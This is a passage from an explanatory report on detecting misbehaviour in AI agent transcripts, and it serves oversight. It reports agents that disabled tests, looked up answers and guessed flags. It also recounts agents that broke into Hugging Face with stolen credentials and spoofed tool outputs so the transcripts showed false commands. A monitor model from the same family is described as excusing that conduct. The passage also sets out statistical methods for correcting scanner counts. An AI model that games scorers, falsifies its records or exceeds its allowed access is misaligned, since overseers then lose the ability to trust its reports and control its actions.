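| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up a newer, repaired version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code just to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

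These rates are lower bounds because the scanner may have missed cases. Most are also based on very few runs. The Cybench figure, for example, comes from three runs by GPT-5 and one by o3. Failed attempts were much more common. According to CAISI, every model in its analysis of flag guessing tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

CAISI began with deliberately overzealous scanners that flagged, for example, any use of the internet. People then narrowed the rubric by reading the flags and the cases on which the three models disagreed. Removing false alarms is easier than noticing a type of cheating that the scanners never flagged. The scanner models also raised fewer false alarms when given the intended solution.

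Some of the false alarms came from CAISI's own instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the Cybench prompt never told models not to look up answers online. CVE-Bench had a rule against looking up any additional information, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the source code. Clearer rules reduced false alarms. They also matter when interpreting an agent's behavior, because an agent that was never told not to look up answers may have invalidated the test by doing so without knowingly breaking a rule.

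Kouremetis and colleagues found far more cheating on the same benchmark. They ran 22 newer models on 23 Cybench tasks without telling them not to cheat, and found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 passes, or 37.1%. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, and the equivalent figure here is 78 of 506, or about 15%. That is still some 50 times as high, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents web search tools and counted any pass with signs of cheating, while CAISI counted only passes that resulted from cheating.

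Neither study measured how much its scanner missed. Kouremetis and colleagues automatically accepted a run as clean if neither the language model nor the search patterns found anything. The UK AI Security Institute did estimate how much its monitor missed, by testing it on cheating that people had already found. That set probably contains few cases that are hard for people to notice, so the estimate may be too favourable.

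### When the test is at fault

Transcripts can reveal scores that are too low as well as scores inflated by cheating. Kirgis and colleagues estimated the share of airline tasks that each of 13 agents would pass five times out of five. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the 25 flawed tasks, which implies an average of less than 2% on the flawed tasks.

Some of the increase may come from how the researchers searched. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, so a hard but fair task was more likely to be suspected than an easy one. But they checked each task by hand, and the Amazon team also flagged 20 of the 25.

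A scanner also found differences between models that their scores did not show. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to make an exception to company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, so an airline choosing between them by score would have missed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a language model used as a scanner may be fit to grade a task it can't be trusted to do, because looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 found nearly all the flawed tasks, but a third of its flags were wrong, and people had to identify the wrong ones.

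### Where scanners tend to fail

Kouremetis and colleagues inspected several hundred transcripts by hand and found that their language model did well on short ones but missed more in those over 100 messages, such as a search for answer files at step 200. They used the search patterns to address this, since a pattern works equally well at any step. Length can also bias a scanner that compares two runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that such a scanner can prefer the longer run even when the extra steps add nothing, and can overlook calls to tools that don't exist. The company can catch these calls with a rule that compares each tool name with the agent's list of tools.

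Scanners are also better at catching explicit signs than subtle ones. When the six judges in Ghafouri's study saw the full transcript, including the reasoning, their flag rates for wrong patients, doses, units and codes were 83 to 93 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on correct ones. For values that the agent had misreported, the difference was only 45 points. Ghafouri then read 40 verdicts that had called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the record but had not treated this as a reason to flag the run. A clearer rubric might fix this.

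A scanner may also find a problem that its rubric has no category for. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone, and personalised the service. The judge noted a problem with the order or its confirmation in 114 test conversations, and in 113 of them it marked the agent down for tone. None of these notes stopped a release, because the company's automatic gate responded only to technical failures. In one batch of 100 conversations, human readers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. Reviewers should read a sample of a scanner's comments as well as its labels, and check that someone acts on them.

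Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Ghafouri's judges at first seemed to do this, because the share of errors they caught was about 10 percentage points lower in runs by agents from their own model family. The difference disappeared once Ghafouri accounted for the types of error in those runs, but one study of six judges doesn't rule out the bias elsewhere. If the company's scanner and its office agent come from the same developer, the reviewers can have another developer's model label the same test runs and compare both sets of labels with the human labels.

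## Combining human and automated results

If the reviewers select a few hundred runs to read by sampling randomly within groups, they can use their findings to correct a scanner's count for all 6,000 runs.

### Correcting the scanner's count

Suppose the company builds a scanner to detect the fault seen in the budget run, where the agent dismissed a warning for a reason the record contradicted. The scanner flags 300 of the 6,000 runs. The reviewers read 150 of the flagged runs and 300 of the unflagged runs, with each sample drawn at random.

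| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the set | 300 | 5,700 |
| Runs people read | 150 | 300 |
| Real cases they found | 90 | 3 |
| Estimated real cases in the group | 180 | 57 |

The estimated total is 180 + 57 = 237 real cases, or 3.95% of all runs. The scanner's recall is 180 out of 237, or about 76%. Its raw flag rate of 5% overstates the real rate because its false alarms (about 120) outnumber the cases it misses (about 57).

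A rough 95% interval for the overall rate adds up the uncertainty from the two groups, each weighted by its share of the runs:

$$3.95\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.05^2 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{150} + 0.95^2 \times \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{300}} \approx 3.95\% \pm 1.1\%$$

That is 2.8% to 5.1%, or about 170 to 305 runs. The second term under the square root, for the unflagged runs, makes up 88% of the total. Each real case the reviewers find in the flagged group represents two runs, while each one in the unflagged group represents 19, so one more case in the unflagged group would noticeably change the estimate.

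Reading 150 more unflagged runs would narrow the interval around the estimated rate from ±1.14 to ±0.96 percentage points, while reading the other 150 flagged runs would narrow it only to ±1.07. Reviewers are often tempted to finish the flagged runs because most of the problems are there, and doing so still makes sense if the company wants to follow up every case.

The formula is also unreliable for a group with only three cases. The exact interval for 3 in 300 is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the scanner could have missed between 12 and 165 cases, which would put its recall between 94% and 52%. Using exact intervals for both groups gives an overall rate of about 3.1% to 5.8%. The upper end has moved more than the lower end, and the reviewers should report this interval instead of the rough one.

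If they had ignored the scanner and read 450 random runs, their interval would have been about ±1.8 points. To match the ±1.1 points they got with the scanner's help, they would have had to read about 1,120 random runs, so the scanner saved them about 670 readings even though it was imperfect.

The correction assumes the human labels are correct. If the reviewers noticed only 80% of the real cases in the runs they read, the estimate should be about 296 cases, which is near the top of the rough interval, and they could not detect this error from the formula. The interval must also be wider if the reviewers picked tasks and read several attempts at each.

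Published flag counts need the same correction. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 replayed coding tasks. If one in 1,000 of the unflagged tasks contained serious misbehaviour, that would add about 54 cases, more than the monitor flagged.

### Using the labels on new runs

The next month brings another 6,000 runs, and the reviewers would like to reuse the labels they already have. Rogan and Gladen published a formula for this in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for evaluations in which a language model does the grading:

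$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that the scanner flags, $q_1$ is its recall (also called sensitivity), and $q_0$ is its specificity, the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. In the first month, $q_1$ was 180/237, or 0.759, and $q_0$ was 5,643/5,763, or 0.979. With a flag rate of 0.05, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.979 - 1}{0.979 + 0.759 - 1} \approx 0.0395$$

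This matches the earlier estimate, as it has to, because both error rates came from the same counts. The agreement only confirms the arithmetic.

It is easy to misuse the formula by calculating the error rates from the 450 readings without weighting them. Recall would then be 90/93 and specificity 297/357, and the formula would give a rate of about −15%. The reviewers had read half of the flagged runs but only one in 19 of the others, so the raw counts overrepresent both false alarms and caught cases. The mistake is obvious here because a rate can't be negative, but with other numbers it could produce a plausible rate.

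Suppose the scanner flags 7% of the runs in the second month. The reviewers could apply their findings from the first month in three ways, which give quite different results.

| Method | What it assumes has stayed the same | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rates found in each group | 60% of flagged runs and 1% of unflagged runs are real cases | 5.1% |
| Subtract the scanner's average error | The flag rate is 1.05 points too high | 5.95% |
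| Rogan-Gladen | The scanner flags 76% of real cases and 2.1% of clean runs | 6.7% |

If the agent has started dismissing warnings more often and the scanner works as before, the third estimate is right. With more real cases, a larger share of the flags will be correct, so the 60% is out of date. Lee and colleagues make this argument in general terms. They simulated a judge whose error rates stayed the same while the true rate differed between the labelled and new data, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

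The flags could also have increased because the mail tool now gives a new, harmless warning that sets off the scanner. In that case, the scanner's specificity has fallen, and Rogan-Gladen overstates the problem more than the other two methods do. The reviewers can't tell from the flag rate which has happened, so they need to read some of the second month's runs.

The second row of the table is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. It takes the scanner's average over all the runs and subtracts the scanner's average error, which is estimated by having people label a random sample of the same runs. In the first month, false alarms added 2 points to the flag rate and misses removed 0.95, so the correction lowers the rate from 5% to 3.95%. The method still works with a poor scanner, but the interval is wider.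 It assumes that the labels are correct and that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs in question (or that the reviewers know each run's chance of selection and weight it accordingly). Applying last month's average error to this month's runs breaks the random-sample assumption.

### When the correction makes things worse

Correcting a scanner's results with human labels doesn't always improve on using the labels alone. If the company's reviewers had used 450 random readings only to estimate the scanner's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen interval would have been about ±2 points, slightly wider than the ±1.8 from counting the cases in those readings and ignoring the scanner. The formula uses the scanner's error rates on the labelled runs, but not the proportion of those runs that were real cases. It therefore still works when the labelled runs come from a set with a different rate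 of real cases, but leaves out useful information when they come from the same set.

Lee and colleagues calculated that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time, assuming the true rate is 50% and the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. None of the seven judging models they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. So for a single set of runs, reviewers should use the weighted count from the first table, and keep Rogan-Gladen for later sets from the same agent.

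The raw score from an automated judge should still be corrected for the judge's mistakes. In a simulation where the judge recognised 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Correction makes the intervals wider, and on Chatbot Arena the corrected intervals were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

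*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators reuse one set of labels for different models. The denominator of the formula, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect scanner and 0 for one that flags real cases and clean runs equally often. The formula divides any error in the estimated rates by $J$, so the same error changes the result about seven times as much at a $J$ of 0.1 as at the company's 0.74.

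Fiedler had two judging models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. When the comparison used the same judge error rates for both Gemma and Qwen, the interval for the difference between them was entirely on the wrong side of zero, so the weaker model looked better. In a simulation with a similarly large difference in $J$, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

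To find out whether a new office agent dismisses fewer warnings than the old one, the company needs human labels for both agents and should report the scanner's $J$ for each, with intervals. If the interval for the difference in $J$ excludes zero, the reviewers shouldn't share labels between the agents. If it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, because a small sample can easily fail to detect a difference.

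### Which runs to send to a person

The company also has to decide which runs need their own human verdict. It should choose most of them because something about the run is doubtful or important.

| Send the run to a person if | Example |
|---|---|
| Checks disagree | A rule finds a warning in the tool outputs, but the scanner reports that there was none |
| The scanner has low confidence | It can't tell whether an automated reply counts as permission |
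| A mistake would be costly | The agent sent a file outside the company, whatever the scanner concluded |
| Reasoning and actions conflict | The agent cites its scope rule, then opens the finance file |
| A random draw selects it | Any run that none of the other rules selected |

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed system of this kind. BLINDSPOT tests whether agents act or refuse correctly over long conversations, some with users who try to manipulate the agent. Fixed rules first check the tool calls, the permissions and the state of the simulated environment. An agent's claim to have shared a file doesn't count unless the environment shows that it did. If the rules can't settle a question, the system puts that one question to a language model with a fixed set of possible answers, and rejects any answer that cites no evidence.

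A person steps in under five conditions:

- the judging models reach materially different verdicts
- a judge's confidence is below a set threshold
- the rules establish what happened, but not whether the agent was right to refuse or go ahead
- something went wrong technically, and it is unclear how this affected the outcome
- the evidence supports more than one plausible reading

All five are signs of doubt, so they would miss a run that every check wrongly passed with high confidence. The company's rules therefore also include a random share of the remaining runs. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 of those runs will very probably include an example of any fault that affects 1% of them.

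The random share also lets reviewers estimate a rate. If they read every run that the rules select, they can count the real cases among those runs exactly. They can then scale up the count from the random share to the size of the group it was drawn from, and add the two numbers. Without the random share, they can report only a minimum.

BLINDSPOT gives the human reviewer a short evidence packet instead of the full record. It contains the user's objective, the relevant policy, the disputed part of the conversation, the tool calls and their outputs, and the state of the environment before and after. The reviewer chooses one of five outcomes, cites the evidence for it and rates their own confidence. The outcome "indeterminate" is reserved for runs that couldn't reach a conclusion, for instance because a service was down, so reviewers can't choose it when they are unsure about a completed run.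 The company should copy this distinction, because a single "unclear" label would mix broken runs with hard cases.

The packet also shows the reviewer the automated checks' verdicts and confidence levels. This saves time, but it encourages the reviewer to agree with one of the judges. The company could withhold the verdicts and the agent's reasoning until the reviewer has judged the actions. The packet should also link to the full transcript. In the budget run, the directory entry that contradicted the agent came two calls before the disputed email, so a packet covering only the email would have left it out.

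### What random review shows about its value

These rules assume that sending something to a reviewer helps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Intervene* by randomly choosing which of an agent's tool calls to review. Their reviewer was another language model, GPT-6 Luna, which reviewed calls before they took effect, while the company's reviewers look at finished runs. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about human review.

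In the main test, agents handled requests from simulated customers of an online shop. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the software let it go ahead or sent it to the reviewer, with equal probability. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Because this choice between review and no review was random, the researchers could compare how often runs succeeded after reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same type, without restarting any run.

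For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, a small model, review increased success on average for both lookups and calls that changed something. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but for changes to payment details the interval for the effect included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but it did help for lookups of customers' account details. A company that saw only the average might have stopped reviewing any lookups.

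Sawarni and colleagues found a similar pattern in ToolSandbox, where agents use a simulated phone. Reviewing calls involving time and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points on average (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing one tool in that group, which turns a date into a timestamp, raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). The second finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons. About two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if review had no effect. The researchers recommend confirming such results in a new trial with the comparison fixed in advance.

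They also tested a more practical setup, in which the reviewer sees every call of one type and no others. They ran nine such policies 456 times each with GPT-5 nano in the shop, and the estimated gain over no review was positive for all nine. But the reviewer was a newer model than the agent and reasoned at length before each verdict, so it is unclear whether review would help a stronger agent as much.

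The company could run the same kind of experiment with human reviewers. It would keep reviewing every call where a mistake would be serious, and randomly choose which borderline calls to review. After a few months, it would know which types of call human review improves, which may not be the ones that look most suspicious.

### How METR and Redwood read the Hugging Face transcripts

The largest published review of this kind followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days working on the review at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on an improvised message board.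 OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. One person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, so three reviewers could have finished only one transcript of that length in six normal working days. The reviewers instead had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read everything, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents sorted messages into categories, searched for particular behaviour and picked out passages for human review. The reviewers inspected those passages and spot-checked the agents' conclusions. However, the agents also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and METR acknowledges that it had to defer to them substantially.

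The agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The investigators used small random samples to check some of the numbers. To find out how complete their transcripts were, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also checked their reconstructed timestamps against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. These checks require little effort because tracing one message takes far less work than reading a transcript. METR's review also found that most of the transcripts lacked a small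 part of the agent's activity.

The company's method of reading a few hundred unflagged runs would have been impossible here. At 100 hours each, even 30 transcripts would take 3,000 hours, and if all 30 were clean, the behaviour could still be present in up to about 10% of the rest. METR therefore gives some figures as minimums. For example, a scanner found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier scan put the figure at around 50%, but it used a looser definition that also covered some other ways of cheating the scorer. Correcting for scanner errors cannot help if the definition is unsettled, as the gap between these two figures illustrates.

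Some agents found a way to replace part of the system that carried out their tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". METR's scanner found clear evidence of such fakes in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. It missed others, including some by the agent that had started the message board, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher. The investigators saw only small fakes that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

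Judging a run by its actions first assumes that the record of those actions is accurate. An agent that can alter the system that runs its commands can also alter what the reviewer sees. Reviewers of such agents need at least one record that the agent can't alter, such as a mail server's log.

Here, the stated reasoning helped expose the false record. After the test with the fake output, the agent noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked. METR found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, possibly because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. When the agents gave a purpose for the tampering in their reasoning, it was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

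The reasoning also changed the interpretation of the attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. According to METR, they seemed mainly to want to know how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as one might assume. They could already generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The reasoning showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway because they thought the results would be useful to the group.

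METR was right to write "seemed", because these are statements about motive and rest mostly on what the agents wrote. METR couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents, so it couldn't rerun them with one factor changed. The explanation is still more credible than it would be for a single run, because it fits the messages and actions of hundreds of agents. For example, they spent days building tools to deceive a scorer that, as far as METR knows, never read their transcripts.

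### When the scanner and the agent make the same mistakes

The remaining 5% or so of the agents in the attack were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used to read the transcripts. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with a harmless-sounding description, to a private Hugging Face code repository. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

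A second opinion from the same model added another excuse. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents were lying but couldn't rule it out, because the same model had knowingly taken part in the attack.

A little arithmetic shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose the company adds a second scanner that also misses 24% of the 237 real cases. If the two scanners' mistakes are independent, they both miss about 6% of the cases, or 14 runs. In general, if each misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

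$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, both scanners miss about 15%, or 35 runs. If they always make the same mistakes, they both miss all 57 and the second scanner adds nothing.

Shared mistakes also weaken the rule that sends runs to a person when the checks disagree. Two scanners that accept the same excuse will agree, often with high confidence, so the run will not reach a reviewer. Agreement between related models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones. The UK AI Security Institute gave the same warning about using GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra.

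Switching to another developer's model may help less than expected. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Gemma 4 31B did much worse on answers from a model in its own family than on Qwen's, with a $J$ of 0.18 compared with 0.53. Mistral Large, which isn't related to either model, showed almost the same gap, so the Gemma answers were probably harder to judge for reasons other than the shared family. A persuasive excuse in a transcript could likewise mislead human reviewers and scanners from any developer.

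The company can measure the overlap by running both scanners on planted cases and counting how many they both miss. The three misses its reviewers found among the unflagged runs are far too few to measure it. For real cases, the company depends on the random share of unflagged runs, read by people who haven't seen either scanner's conclusions. If readers see the scanner's explanation first, they may accept the same excuse the scanner did, and the corrected rate will then include the mistake that the reading was supposed to remove.
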